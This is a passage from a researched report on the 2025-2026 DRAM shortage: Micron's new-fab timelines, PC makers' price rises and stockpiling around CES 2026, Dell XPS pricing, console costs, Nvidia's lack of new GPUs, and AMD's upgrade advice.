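Changeovers cost a memory maker little money in a glut, when some of its machines would be idle anyway, but in January 2026 every hour lost to them left Micron with fewer chips to sell at record prices. The request therefore made sense for Micron, and it could also have helped device makers as a group by increasing the total number of chips.

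Offering fewer memory sizes would hurt individual manufacturers and their customers. Laptop and phone makers use memory sizes to separate cheap models from expensive ones, and they charge a lot for the upgrades. If a manufacturer drops its 24GB model, someone who finds 16GB too small has to pay for 32GB. The effect on the shortage would also depend on which sizes remained. If most manufacturers settled on 16GB, the same chips would go into more devices, but if they settled on 32GB, the larger memories might use up the extra output. Moore did not say which sizes Micron preferred or how much output it expected to gain, so it is hard to tell how much the change would help.

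### From a finished building to usable supply

Micron's main hope for a large increase in output was its first new fab in Idaho. Moore said the company had broken ground there three years earlier and had moved the opening up from late 2027 to mid-2027, but he did not expect "real output, meaningful output" until 2028.

Most of that delay comes after builders finish the cleanroom. Technicians connect each production machine to power, cooling water, gases and chemicals, then run wafers through it to check that it performs its step consistently. A chip passes through hundreds of steps, so one machine that performs badly can ruin the chip.

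The fab then produces its first complete wafers, which Micron had scheduled for mid-2027. Many of the chips on these wafers may not work. Engineers trace the faults and adjust the process until the yield, the share of good chips on each wafer, is high enough to make chips at a reasonable cost. They can copy much of the process from an older fab, but they still have to prove that it works on the new machines.

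Customers then have to approve the chips. Micron tests samples for reliability, for example by running them at high temperatures, and customers try them in their own servers, laptops or phones. They do this even for a design they already buy, because small differences between factories can cause errors. Zuhair adds that the process takes longer because AI customers are especially demanding about technology and yield.

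Filling the fab by installing more machines and starting more wafers each month makes sense only after approval. Another company may then have to mount the chips on modules or build them into a device before anyone can buy them. Because some of these stages overlap, Micron could hope to get from first wafers to substantial output in well under two years.

The company's later fabs were further away:

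| Micron fab | Construction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, first | Began about three years before the interview | First wafers in mid-2027, meaningful output in 2028 |
| Idaho, second | To begin in 2026 | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| New York, first | Began on 16 January 2026 | From 2030 |

If the second Idaho fab takes as long to become useful as the first, it will not make much difference before 2029. TrendForce reported that a second New York fab would follow in 2033 and a fourth in 2045. Micron also warned in December that cleanrooms were taking longer to build in every region, so bringing dates forward was likely to become harder.

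A week after CES, Micron broke ground in New York. Its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said afterwards that the shortage was "really unprecedented" and had accelerated over the past quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is 'Unprecedented'* (2026).

In the quoted passages, Moore was explaining when Micron's new Idaho fab would deliver, but Wccftech presented the interview as a forecast that the shortage would not improve before 2028. A fall in demand could have ended the shortage earlier. Moore's timetable for the fab held up well over the following months. The Miami Herald reported that, around the time of its June 2026 results, Micron still expected the first wafers by mid-2027 and most of the increase in 2028. If read as a market forecast, his account may have been too hopeful, since by 1 October Micron expected the shortage to worsen through 2028 (Swain,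 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*).

### Had Micron abandoned consumers?

Micron's decision to close Crucial had made it more unpopular with PC enthusiasts than its competitors. Zuhair began by asking Moore whether memory suppliers were leaving consumers behind. Moore answered that this perception "may not be exactly correct". He said Micron was still trying to help consumers, but through "different channels". It sold memory such as LPDDR5 to companies like Dell and Asus for use in their products, and was in contact with every PC brand.

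This fairly answers the broadest version of the complaint, that Micron had left the consumer market altogether. Most people get their memory inside a finished laptop or phone and never buy a separate module, and Micron's mobile and PC unit still brought in nearly a third of its revenue.

Tom's Hardware's *Micron addresses Crucial exit backlash* called Moore's point technically correct but, with prices rising so fast, of little comfort to people who build or upgrade their own computers. They could still buy modules from other brands, some of which might contain Micron chips, but they were losing a supplier that made its own chips.

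Moore also left unclear how much memory laptop and phone makers were getting. The mobile and PC unit's revenue grew by 13% in the quarter to November, although Micron said the unit shipped less memory than in the previous quarter, so the whole increase came from higher prices. Over the year, the unit's gross margin doubled and its gross profit more than tripled, from about $0.7 billion to about $2.3 billion. These figures fit poorly with the idea that closing Crucial would free more chips for ordinary laptops, although one quarter doesn't establish a trend and shipments can fall for seasonal reasons.

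Sadana's explanation in December also fits poorly with it. He wanted to supply "faster-growing segments", which describes cloud companies much better than PC makers, whose sales IDC expected to fall in 2026. Micron itself warned that a lack of memory might hold back some PC shipments that year. Micron was in contact with every PC brand, but that did not mean it would supply all of them with as much memory as they wanted.

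The new fabs might not help consumers straight away either. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Micron was so far behind on its orders that the first extra chips would go towards existing demand, and prices for PC builders might take months longer to change.

Chinese memory makers were one possible source of additional supply. HP might use memory from CXMT in its consumer products, according to reports, and Zuhair asked Moore whether Micron was worried about losing such business. Moore said that suppliers in China did "a great job" in the markets they chose to serve, though they did not pursue every market, and that he welcomed competition from any region. Micron had already sold all its 2026 output, so it had little to lose in the short run if a PC maker bought some memory elsewhere.

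## PC makers before and during the show: prices, stockpiles and silence

Before CES opened, the biggest PC makers had told business customers to expect higher prices. But at the show, Lenovo, HP, Dell and Asus presented impressive new laptops while "carefully skirting around the issue" of memory and storage costs, according to Windows Central's *4 laptop features I expect will get worse* (2026).

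### Price notices before the show

Framework, a small American company whose laptops owners can repair and upgrade themselves, was among the first to act. It stopped selling separate memory modules in November 2025 and raised the price of at least one system every month after that, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026). Fast Company Middle East reported that Framework had also raised its memory prices repeatedly, and that even a laptop with only 8GB of memory cost $90 more than in September. It also reported that the desktop maker CyberPower had raised all its prices in December.

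Dell told staff in a memo on 9 December that prices for business customers would rise on 17 December, Windows Central (2025) reported. The increases ranged from 10% to 30%, depending on the contract, according to TrendForce's *Dell Reportedly Plans 10–30% Hikes on Commercial PCs From Dec. 17* (2025). This round did not apply to consumer laptops, but business customers bring in about 85% of the PC division's revenue, according to TweakTown's *Dell says RAM shortages are 'out of control'*.

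Lenovo warned customers that all its existing quotations would expire on 1 January and advised them to order as soon as possible, according to TrendForce's *Memory Crunch Hits PCs* (2025). Lenovo blamed the memory shortage and the rush by companies to adopt AI. The advice was useful to anyone who needed new PCs anyway, but it also brought Lenovo's sales forward, and early orders use up memory sooner.

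Asus followed with a letter to partners from Liao Yi-Xiang, who runs its systems business. He wrote that the company would make "strategic price adjustments for certain product combinations" from 5 January, the day before CES began. He specified no amounts or products, according to Tom's Guide's *Asus confirms price hikes just days ahead of CES 2026* (2026). Asus's Taiwanese office confirmed that the letter was genuine but said it was not meant for the public.

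Notebookcheck, which reported that confirmation, probably misread the letter as covering only memory modules and SSDs. In the English translation on Steam Deck HQ, Asus gives the higher prices of memory and storage as a reason for the increase but doesn't limit the increase to those products.

Laptop prices in Taiwan rose that week. A large retailer in Taipei's Guanghua electronics market added about NT$6,000, or 15–20%, to the prices of Acer, HP, Dell, MSI and Gigabyte laptops, following an increase by Asus. TrendForce, citing Taiwanese media, also reported that Lenovo was raising prices across its entire range from 5 January. Retail prices don't show how much the manufacturers were charging, because shops can also raise prices on laptops they bought earlier at the old price.

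On 18 December, IDC reported that Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and Asus had all warned clients of price increases of 15–20% and new contract terms. Two weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware had cited a report in The Register that Dell, Lenovo and HP planned to charge 5% more for PCs and 15% more for servers. Given these differences, IDC's range is better read as a rough guide than as an increase all five companies had settled on.

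The 15–20% figure was plausible. HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, said that memory made up roughly 15–18% of the cost of a typical PC. If the parts of a PC cost $500, memory accounts for $75 to $90. The autumn's 45–50% rise in DRAM contract prices and the further 55–60% rise that TrendForce forecast for early 2026 would together add $94 to $126, or 19–25%, to the cost. If Lores's figure already included the autumn increase, the remaining rise would add only $41 to $54, or 8–11%.

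If that PC sells for $800, a 15–20% price increase adds $120 to $160. That would cover the DRAM in most cases and leave some money for the SSD, which was also getting more expensive.

### What Dell told investors

Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, had discussed the shortage at length on 25 November, when the company presented its quarterly results. "We have not seen costs move at the rate that we've seen," he said, according to the transcript from Dell (2025). He had been through about seven DRAM cycles in 40 years and said the last one on this scale was in 2016 and 2017. This time, NAND flash, hard disks and the most advanced processors were also scarce.

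Clarke expected parts to be scarce as well as expensive, and told investors that "there's not going to be enough parts". The first rule of Dell's supply chain was therefore to get the parts before working out what to charge for them.

Clarke told Dell's shareholders that in normal times the company can recover about two-thirds of a cost increase within 90 days. If a laptop's parts become $60 more expensive, for example, Dell would usually pass on about $40 of that in the first three months. He expected to do better this time, partly because parts would be scarce, and customers who can't easily find another supplier have less power to refuse a higher price.

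Dell raised its business prices on 17 December, midway through a quarter ending in January for which Clarke had said the cost outlook was largely unchanged. Its component costs had fallen in the previous quarter. Dell may have been charging for costs it expected later, since Clarke said the staff who set special prices already had the company's best guesses of costs for the coming year. Some of the PCs ordered in late December would also contain memory that Dell had yet to buy.

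Dell gave little sign that it was building a stockpile. Its chief financial officer, David Kennedy, saw "no discernible change" in the pattern of its purchase commitments or its inventory. The value of its inventory had fallen by about $300 million in a quarter, but that figure covers all of Dell's goods, including AI servers, so it doesn't rule out a larger stock of memory. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked Clarke whether Dell had bought parts below the current market price and how long they would last. Clarke talked about customer contracts, scarcity and pricing, but did not answer the question. He had said earlier that Dell had long-term agreements with DRAM and NAND makers.

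### How much more did an XPS cost?

Dell's new XPS 14 and XPS 16 were the most common example of the shortage at CES. Dell representatives first told Engadget that the laptops would start at $1,650 and $1,850 (*CES 2026 proved the PC industry is hosed this year*, 2026). When they went on sale on 6 January, the cheapest versions cost $2,050 and $2,200.

Engadget compared these prices with $1,699 and $1,899 for "last year's models", an increase of 21% for the XPS 14 and 16% for the XPS 16. But Dell had announced those earlier prices at CES 2024, two years before. In 2025 Dell dropped the XPS name and sold the corresponding laptops as the Dell 14 Premium and Dell 16 Premium. Windows Central's *Dell's new flagship laptops just dropped with a sleek launch deal* (2025) listed them at $1,650 and $1,800 before a discount. The January prices were 24% and 22% higher than those.

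| Starting price | 14-inch | 16-inch |
|---|---|---|
| XPS, announced at CES 2024 | $1,699 | $1,899 |
| Dell Premium, 2025 | $1,650 | $1,800 |
| XPS, as first given to Engadget | $1,650 | $1,850 |
| XPS, on sale 6 January 2026 | $2,050 | $2,200 |
| XPS, cheapest version in February 2026 | $1,600 | $1,750 |

None of these percentages compares equivalent versions, because Dell had not yet released the basic ones. Dell's *This is XPS Now* (2026), published the day before sales began, said that only "limited configurations" were available and promised starting versions "well under $2000" in February. Dell announced this at the launch, before the criticism, although Engadget did not add it to its article until 12 January.

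The basic versions arrived on 12 February, a week early. *Dell XPS 14 and XPS 16 with Core Ultra 7 355* (Ngo, 2026) gives their prices as $1,600 and $1,750. These starting prices were about 3% lower than those of the 2025 models. Dell may have had to keep them down because of competition. Engadget noted during the show that Apple was still charging $1,599 for its 14-inch MacBook Pro.

The basic XPS 14 has a low starting price but only 16GB of memory. The versions on sale in January had a faster Intel processor, the Core Ultra X7 358H, and in February Dell still sold 32GB or more only with that processor. Some of the $450 that Dell charged for 32GB may therefore have paid for the processor, but a customer who needed only the memory had to pay for both.

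Dell may have held back the cheaper versions because of the shortage. When memory is scarce, a company earns more from each chip by putting it in a $2,050 laptop than in a $1,600 one. But the delay may also have been ordinary launch planning, because Dell had started with expensive versions in 2025 too, before the worst of the shortage. At that launch, the Dell 16 Premium started at $2,700, and the entry model with an Nvidia graphics chip was not yet available, according to Windows Central's *Dell's XPS replacements are here, but only with Intel for now*.

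### Asus expected everyone to raise prices

Sascha Krohn, Asus's global director of technical marketing, spoke more openly than most. "I believe everybody's going to have to increase prices," he told Carcasole on 9 December, at a Toronto preview of the products Asus would show at CES (*"Everybody's Going to Have to Increase Prices", Says ASUS*). He expected this to affect everything with memory or flash chips, including consoles, phones and tablets.

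Krohn's prediction was right, but he stressed that it was his own opinion. He had heard nothing inside Asus about a price increase, and the company didn't send its letter to partners until later that month.

He also explained why many laptops were still cheap in December. When Asus plans a laptop, it forecasts how many it will sell each month and agrees with suppliers on how many screens and memory chips it will need. If the laptop sells better than expected, Asus has to buy more parts later at whatever they cost by then.

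Suppose a company has agreed to buy memory for 100,000 laptops at $60 per laptop, but the price doubles and it needs enough for 130,000. Memory for the extra 30,000 costs $120 per laptop, which raises the average to about $74, an increase of 23%. A competitor with no agreement pays the doubled price for all its memory. The agreement gives the company a lot of protection, but less if the laptop sells well than if it sells badly.

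Krohn expected the higher prices to take several months to reach shops. He had been telling friends that the recent Black Friday deals were probably the best they would see for a while, but he would not guess how long.

Asus's co-chief executive, Samson Hu, told Taiwan's Commercial Times that memory prices were unlikely to ease before the first half of 2026. TrendForce reported that he planned to adjust prices, specifications and the product mix according to demand. That plan gave Asus more options than raising all its prices at once, and helps explain why its letter was vague.

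### Lenovo's stockpile

Lenovo entered the shortage in a stronger position than its competitors. It sold 70.8 million PCs in 2025, about a quarter of the market, while HP, in second place, sold 57.5 million. In November, Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025) reported that Lenovo had begun to stockpile memory. Gizmodo's *What Happens When PC Memory Prices Are Too Much to Handle?* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Lenovo's stock was about 50% larger than usual.

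Steve Long, who heads the commercial side of Lenovo's device business, told Gizmodo at CES that the company had made long-term agreements in late September and October to cover the memory it expected to need in 2026. When Gizmodo asked whether Samsung was Lenovo's main supplier, Long would say only that the company used "multiple vendors".

The agreements probably mattered more than the stockpile. These reports don't include Lenovo's usual stock level, but if it normally kept enough memory for eight weeks, for example, 50% more would last another four. That would help with a late delivery or a sudden price rise, but it wouldn't supply the company for a year.

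Neither measure stopped Lenovo's costs from rising. Long told Gizmodo that suppliers were charging the company more. He did not say whether the agreements fixed the price or only the quantity. Another Lenovo executive, Marco Andresen, had told The Register in December that the cost increase was "more than any player can mitigate".

A large stockpile mainly protects a PC maker's production and profits, and customers may not benefit much from it. A laptop maker that stocked up on cheap memory can still charge as much as competitors who have to buy expensive memory, and it will need the extra money when it replaces its stock. The reported price increase across Lenovo's range on 5 January came while the company was better supplied than most.

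Long expected smaller PC makers to have a harder time, and said Lenovo "wouldn't mind" some consolidation. IDC had predicted the same, and thought the big brands might also win over PC gamers, who could find a ready-made computer better value than separate parts. Some small assemblers had begun selling PCs without memory, according to a passage from The Verge quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This mainly helps customers who have old modules to reuse.

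### Does stockpiling make the shortage worse?

One objection to Lenovo's stockpiling is that it made the shortage worse for everyone else. Factories couldn't produce much more memory in the short run, so any extra chips Lenovo stored were chips another company couldn't buy. This gave other companies a reason to stockpile too, before prices rose again.

Lenovo's stockpiling alone probably had only a small effect. If the company added four weeks' worth of memory at its 2025 sales rate, the extra stock would be enough for about 5.4 million PCs, or 87 million gigabytes if each PC has 16GB. The industry's revenue and average price in the third quarter of 2026 imply that it sold nearly 13 billion gigabytes of DRAM that quarter. Lenovo's extra stock would be about 0.7% of that, or a slightly larger share of the smaller output in late 2025.

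If every PC maker did the same, the extra stock would equal nearly 3% of a quarter's output, which is significant when suppliers have so little in reserve.

IDC found that distributors and shops were also building stocks, buying more finished PCs before prices went up. This made sales in the last quarter of 2025 look stronger than expected. The memory in those stored PCs couldn't be used elsewhere, just like the chips Lenovo had stockpiled. Lenovo's advice to order early encouraged buyers to stock up.

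Some of the extra demand from stockpiling should later reverse, however, because a company that fills its warehouse in November can buy less in March. That would ease the shortage only once companies felt safe enough to reduce their stocks, and in January most forecasts gave them little reason to. Stockpiling still made sense for each company, since a competitor would probably have bought the chips otherwise.

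### Less memory or more expensive laptops

A PC maker can also use less memory in each computer. Clarke told investors that manufacturers had reduced specifications in earlier shortages and would probably do so again, mostly in cheaper models. Windows Central's reporter expected some basic laptops to return to 8GB of memory, after 16GB had become normal, and to have 256GB of storage or less.

Fitting laptops with 8GB of memory instead of 16GB saves money and lets PC makers build twice as many with the same supply of memory chips. But an 8GB laptop can become slow with many programs open, and thin models with soldered memory can't be upgraded later. An 8GB laptop also can't qualify as a Copilot+ PC, which needs 16GB.

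Dell seemed less worried than before about losing the AI label. Kevin Terwilliger, its head of product, said before the show that people were "not buying based on AI" and that AI probably confused them. His remarks, reported in PC Gamer's *Dell's CES 2026 chat was the most pleasingly un-AI briefing I've had* (2026), were about marketing rather than memory. Still, if customers don't choose laptops for AI features, a manufacturer has less to lose by offering 16GB instead of 32GB, or even by going below Microsoft's minimum in its cheapest models.

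Long told Gizmodo that Lenovo, by contrast, expected more PCs to become premium products, with more memory, more storage and faster processors. Higher memory costs matter less for expensive laptops, since an extra $60 is 12% of the price of a $500 laptop but only 3% of the price of a $2,000 one. But these laptops use more of the scarce chips, and many people can't afford them.

Gizmodo suggested that people with cheap laptops might have to rely more on cloud services, which run demanding work in data centres. They would then pay subscriptions to the kind of companies whose demand had made their laptop's memory expensive. Long expected "a hybrid world" in which PCs still did some of the work.

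PC makers can also save memory by delaying products, but by mid-January there was little clear evidence that the large ones were doing so. South Korean media reported that Lenovo, HP and Dell were reconsidering their plans for 2026, including those for AI PCs. Dell had scheduled its cheaper XPS 13 for later in the year without giving a reason, which is weak evidence of a delay caused by the shortage.

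### Who would talk about it

PC makers were less silent about memory before CES than Engadget's coverage suggested. Its reporter wrote that every PC maker he had asked before the show, including Dell and Acer, refused to comment on the memory market, and he found it notable that an executive from the chip designer AMD had discussed it at all. But Dell's Clarke had answered investors' questions about memory for much of an hour in November. He also raised the subject himself at Dell's product briefing for CES, saying that the company was about to enter 2026 "with a memory shortage that is pretty significant". Dell also told Gizmodo that it would change its prices depending on what happened.

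Acer and Asus told Taiwan's Commercial Times that the industry agreed on passing higher memory costs on to customers. HP's Lores had warned that the second half of 2026 could be especially difficult and that HP would raise prices if necessary. Neither Acer nor HP gave a percentage in these remarks, so they only partly support IDC's figure of 15–20%.

PC makers said that memory was scarce and that prices would rise, but they avoided saying how much more a particular laptop would cost or how much memory they had in stock. In his interview, Long likewise confirmed Lenovo's agreements but not its main supplier or its future prices.

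Krohn said that most companies kept quiet "for obvious reasons" and was surprised that some competitors had announced price increases. He didn't say what the reasons were, but a company that announces a higher price first may lose customers to one that waits, and a warning about costs spoils the launch of a new laptop. Engadget's reporter thought manufacturers might also have been hoping the market would calm down before they had to set prices.

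PC makers had more reason to warn business customers than consumers. Businesses buy hundreds or thousands of PCs at a time, often on quotations that are valid for weeks, so a manufacturer that gives no warning may have to honour a price that no longer covers its costs. A warning can also persuade businesses to buy sooner. For consumers, PC makers could change the price on a website when they needed to.

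## Graphics cards and gaming hardware at the show

People who play games on a desktop PC pay for both the DDR modules in the computer and the GDDR memory soldered to the graphics card. AMD's top gaming card, the Radeon RX 9070 XT, has 16GB of GDDR6. A PC with that card and 32GB of DDR memory contains 48GB of DRAM, three times as much as a basic XPS 14.

Consoles have less memory, but their makers can't raise prices as easily. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge Squeezes Game Console Margins* (2025) explains that these companies earn most of their profit from games and subscriptions, and gradually cut console prices to attract more players. If a console's parts cost $400, a 15% increase adds $60. A company that earns $20 on each game would need the average owner to buy three more games to make up the difference.

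A console maker can't easily save money by using less memory either. Every PlayStation 5 game, for example, relies on the console having a certain amount, so many would not run on a cheaper version with half as much. HotHardware's *RAMmageddon Memory Crisis May Hit PC And Phone Specs Hard* therefore considered consoles more likely to go up in price than to have their specifications reduced.

The table shows TrendForce's December 2025 forecasts for three consoles, which appeared in Evertiq's *Rising memory prices force console makers to rethink pricing* (2025).

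| | PS5 Pro | Switch 2 | Xbox Series X |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 16GB GDDR6, 2GB DDR5 | 12GB LPDDR5X | 16GB GDDR6 |
| Storage | 2TB | 256GB | 2TB |
| Rise in total parts cost, Q1 2025 to Q3 2026 | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| Memory and storage as a share of parts cost, Q3 2026 | 36% | 23% | 42% |

Nintendo's Switch 2 has the smallest share, partly because it has little storage. But Nintendo was already paying 41% more for the console's 12GB of DRAM, according to TweakTown's *Nintendo paying 41% more for RAM chips used in Switch 2*.

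TrendForce expected console shipments to fall by 4.4% in 2026, instead of the 3.5% it had forecast earlier. In an earlier shortage, in 2021, Sony cut PS5 production from 16 million to 15 million because it couldn't get enough chips. This time TrendForce was more worried about weak demand, since fewer people would want a console several years old if its price didn't come down. Microsoft had already raised the price of the 2TB Xbox Series X to as much as $800.

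### No new graphics card from Nvidia

Nvidia designs the main chip, called a graphics processing unit (GPU), in most gaming graphics cards. Burnes (2026) wrote in *Watch The GeForce On Community Update Video For CES 2026*, published on the company's website on 5 January, that "no new GPUs will be announced". Nvidia had brought new GPUs to every CES since 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *For the first time in 5 years*.

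Visitors could still see new graphics cards. Nvidia listed models from its partners, such as an Asus ProArt version of the RTX 5090, but these used chips from the existing RTX 50 series.

The notice gave no reason. Many PC gamers had expected an improved RTX 50 Super series because Nvidia launched the RTX 40 Super cards at CES 2024, a year after the first RTX 40 desktop models. But Nvidia had never confirmed the series.

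The best evidence that memory was responsible came after the show. The Information's *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage* cited two people with direct knowledge who said Nvidia would release no new gaming GPU in 2026. GameRevolution's *Nvidia Will Delay RTX 50 'Super' Cards Amid Storage Issues* said executives decided in December to delay the Super cards. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* added that Nvidia had reportedly finished the design but had not confirmed the plan. Both articles draw on The Information's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

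The reported design of the Super cards would have been a bad fit for a shortage. They were supposed to have 50% more memory than the existing cards, according to heise online's *Nvidia Graphics Cards*. This required newer 3GB chips in place of 2GB ones, and KitGuru reported that the 3GB chips were especially scarce. Even with enough 3GB chips, two 24GB cards would use as much memory as three 16GB cards.

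KitGuru also suggested that Nvidia had little need to improve its cards, because AMD had nothing to match the RTX 5080 or 5090 and was not expected to release its next generation until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia skips new GPUs at CES 2026* instead linked the lack of new cards to Nvidia's move from selling individual chips to selling whole AI systems such as Vera Rubin. Both explanations are compatible with a memory shortage, which makes an unnecessary new product even less attractive. Memory probably played a part, but the claim that it was the main reason still depends on two unnamed people.

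### Huang's answers to the press

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered reporters' questions for 90 minutes the day after his speech. A GamesBeat reporter asked him whether he worried that gamers would resent AI for making their hardware more expensive, and whether he wished he had bought a DRAM factory. Huang answered only the question about the factory, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hopes AI will help gaming rather than hurt*.

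He said that Nvidia bought memory directly from every supplier and was one of the largest buyers in the world. It was the first customer for HBM4, and he was "not expecting anybody else to use HBM4 for some time". All the HBM suppliers were preparing their factories for Nvidia's orders. But Nvidia was unlikely to remain the only customer for long, because AMD had designed its Helios system around HBM4. AMD announced at the show that one rack would hold up to 31 terabytes across 72 processors, Engadget reported.

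Huang said Nvidia had planned its supply of GDDR for graphics cards with memory makers "for quite some time". Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Reveals Why the Company Is "Immune" to Memory Shortages* that the company told financial analysts in a separate session that it had made large advance payments to suppliers so that they could expand. The payments gave Nvidia more protection than most PC makers had, because a memory maker can add capacity with less risk when a customer has already paid for some of it.

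Nvidia's strong position did not guarantee a good supply of gaming cards, because its AI systems competed with them for the same memory makers' wafers. Its most expensive AI processors sold for more than €20,000 each, so it had good reason to put AI orders first. Huang did not say how many gaming cards Nvidia's GDDR agreements would cover.

Huang's broader answer was that "the world is going to need more fabs", but most of the new factories that memory makers had planned would not produce much before 2028. He also expected data centres to become "gigantic", in which case they could use much of the additional memory.

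He came closest to addressing the question about resentment later in the session, when he said that AI and gaming had helped each other. Gaming cards had made modern AI possible, he said, and AI had given gamers DLSS, Nvidia's software for producing more detailed and smoother images. PC Gamer's *Who asked for this?* described "a lot of negativity from gaming audiences" towards AI in response to the show, along with frequent complaints about prices. This was a writer's impression from online comments, so it doesn't show how common the feeling was.

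### Could Nvidia bring back older cards?

Paul Alcorn of Tom's Hardware asked Huang whether Nvidia could ease high prices by making more of its older GPUs, or more cards with less memory. Some shops were charging $4,000 for an RTX 5090, which had launched at $1,999. Huang replied, "Yeah, possibly." He added that Nvidia might also bring its latest AI technology to older GPUs, which would take "a fair amount of engineering". He said, "I'll go back and take a look at this. It's a good idea."

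Tom's Hardware published the full exchange in *CEO Jensen Huang says Nvidia could potentially resurrect old GPUs*. Huang promised only to consider the idea, and it isn't clear whether by "good idea" he meant making older cards again or giving them newer software. TechRadar, in *'It's a good idea'*, thought he more likely meant the software.

Rumours at the time centred on the RTX 3060, a mid-range card from 2021. Samsung makes its GPU with an older manufacturing process, which may have more factory capacity than the processes used for the newest chips. The card also uses GDDR6 memory, while the RTX 50 series mostly uses GDDR7, which is harder to produce. Nvidia could therefore build more RTX 3060s without taking GPUs or GDDR7 away from its current cards.

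Reviving the RTX 3060 would help more with a shortage of GPUs than with a shortage of memory, because the standard card has 12GB of GDDR6, which still comes from the same few memory makers. AMD's current cards also use GDDR6, so a large new order from Nvidia could make their memory more expensive.

Cards with less memory would help more directly, just as 8GB laptops would. But a game may need more than 8GB for its images and scenery. The card then has to fetch some of this data from the PC's much slower main memory, and the game may stutter.

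Newer software could make an older card more useful. With DLSS, the card draws a smaller picture and an AI model fills in the missing detail. If a game runs internally at 1920 by 1080 pixels on a 3840 by 2160 screen, the card draws only a quarter of the pixels in the usual way. But the AI model also needs processing power. TechRadar reported that in early tests DLSS 4.5, which Nvidia introduced at CES, reduced performance by about 20% on RTX 2000 and 3000 cards compared with the previous version. A drop of that size would take a game from 60 frames a second to about 48.

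### AMD expected gamers to upgrade one part at a time

AMD's David McAfee, who manages its Ryzen processors and Radeon graphics cards, was much more willing to discuss memory. "There is no product that has memory in it that's immune," he told reporters, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD CES 2026 gaming trends press Q&A roundtable transcript*. When asked whether graphics memory had any special protection, he said it comes from the same manufacturers as other memory.

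McAfee told TweakTown that he was "not concerned" about a GPU shortage in 2026 and that AMD had long partnerships with all the DRAM makers. But he would not promise that prices would stay the same, according to *AMD responds to concerns that there will be a Radeon GPU shortage*.

He expected more gamers to replace single parts instead of buying or building a new PC. Retailers had told AMD that more customers were buying a processor without a motherboard, the main circuit board that holds the processor and memory. These customers were presumably upgrading a PC they already had.

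This works particularly well with AM4, the socket AMD introduced for its desktop processors in 2016. AM4 motherboards use DDR4 memory, while the newer AM5 boards accept only DDR5. Someone with a Ryzen 5 2600 from 2018 can often keep their memory, motherboard and graphics card and switch to a much faster Ryzen 5000 processor by updating the motherboard's built-in software and swapping the chip.

Moving to AM5 means replacing the processor, motherboard and memory together. With 32GB of DDR5, this cost well over $1,000 at the time of the show, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen chief teases return of older Zen 3 chips*. The cheaper upgrade may still require buying memory, because many older PCs have only 8GB or 16GB. DDR4 was also becoming more expensive, although McAfee said its price had recently been steadier than DDR5's.

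McAfee estimated that AM4 still made up 30–40% of "our total sales". He must have meant sales of desktop processors or a similar part of the business, because AMD also sells large numbers of laptop and data-centre chips that don't use the socket. A year earlier, he had told TechPowerUp (2025) that worldwide desktop sales were split almost evenly between AM4 and AM5.

AM4's share had started to rise slightly in December, as memory prices became harder to predict. AM4 mattered less in North America than in many other parts of the world; McAfee said at least 80–90% of the North American market had moved to AM5.

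One obstacle was that AMD had stopped making some of the best AM4 processors. Club386's *AMD is 'definitely looking' at AM4 products* reported that prices for the Ryzen 7 5800X3D were climbing on eBay. McAfee said AMD was "very actively working on" bringing products back. AMD later did so, announcing a tenth-anniversary edition of the 5800X3D at the 2026 Computex trade fair in Taipei.

### Why a large cache makes slow memory matter less

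The "X3D" in the name refers to an extra layer of cache stacked with the processor. Cache is a small, very fast memory that holds copies of data the processor is likely to need again. When the data isn't there, the processor has to fetch it from DRAM, which takes much longer.

Suppose the cache takes 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to deliver data, a fast DRAM kit takes 80 and a slower kit takes 100. If the processor finds what it needs in the cache 80% of the time, the average wait is 24 nanoseconds with the fast kit and 28 with the slow one, a difference of 17%. If a larger cache raises that share to 95%, the averages are 13.5 and 14.5 nanoseconds, and the difference falls to 7%.

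McAfee therefore advised people building a PC with an X3D processor not to pay extra for the fastest memory. He also said that many popular games ran nearly as well with one memory module as with two, though he did not recommend this for everyone. (With two modules the processor can transfer about twice as much data at once.)

The advice was sound for gaming, but it would also help sell X3D processors, which cost more because stacking the cache is expensive. McAfee himself had told TechPowerUp that the extra cache offered little benefit in programs such as Photoshop. Gamers would also still need the same amount of memory, and even slow kits had become much more expensive.

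Rahul Tikoo, head of AMD's client business, seemed less worried about memory prices. He said customers could choose from processors at "all kinds of price points", according to Tom's Hardware's *Senior AMD executive suggests consumers buy cheap CPUs*. A cheaper processor leaves more money for memory, but for many people the saving would not cover the rise in memory prices.

### McAfee's forecast

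McAfee expected prices to stabilise within three to six months. He thought big customers had caused much of the recent volatility by rushing to secure DRAM after the large AI deals of the autumn. If he was right, prices could settle once those customers had what they needed. He still said memory would cost more on every platform, and he did not predict a return to the old prices.

Even this cautious forecast was too optimistic. DRAM revenue rose another 59.5% in the second quarter of 2026, far more than factories could have raised output. In an interview at Computex, McAfee said DDR5 prices were unlikely to return to more normal levels for about two years, according to DLCompare's *AMD warns DDR5 prices may stay elevated until 2028 amid AI demand*.

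### Consoles and handhelds

Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo do not appear to have commented on memory at CES. The AFP report in The Star named game consoles among the devices that need DRAM but quoted no console maker. That week, Parekh quoted an article suggesting that the cost of parts could raise the price of the next Xbox and affect Sony's plans for a PlayStation 6.

Lenovo announced a version of its Legion Go 2 handheld gaming PC that runs Valve's SteamOS operating system instead of Windows. It was due in June at a starting price of $1,199, according to Engadget's *Lenovo reveals a SteamOS variant of the Legion Go 2 at CES*.

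The SteamOS version of Lenovo's Legion Go 2 cost $100 more than the same hardware with Windows, according to heise online's *Lenovo Handheld*. It was three times the price of Valve's cheapest handheld, the Steam Deck LCD, which Valve had recently discontinued, according to GamesRadar+'s *The SteamOS Lenovo Legion Go 2 is now official*. A version without Windows would normally cost less, because PC makers pay Microsoft for Windows. Lenovo may have set the newer price with higher memory prices in mind, but neither article gives the company's reason.

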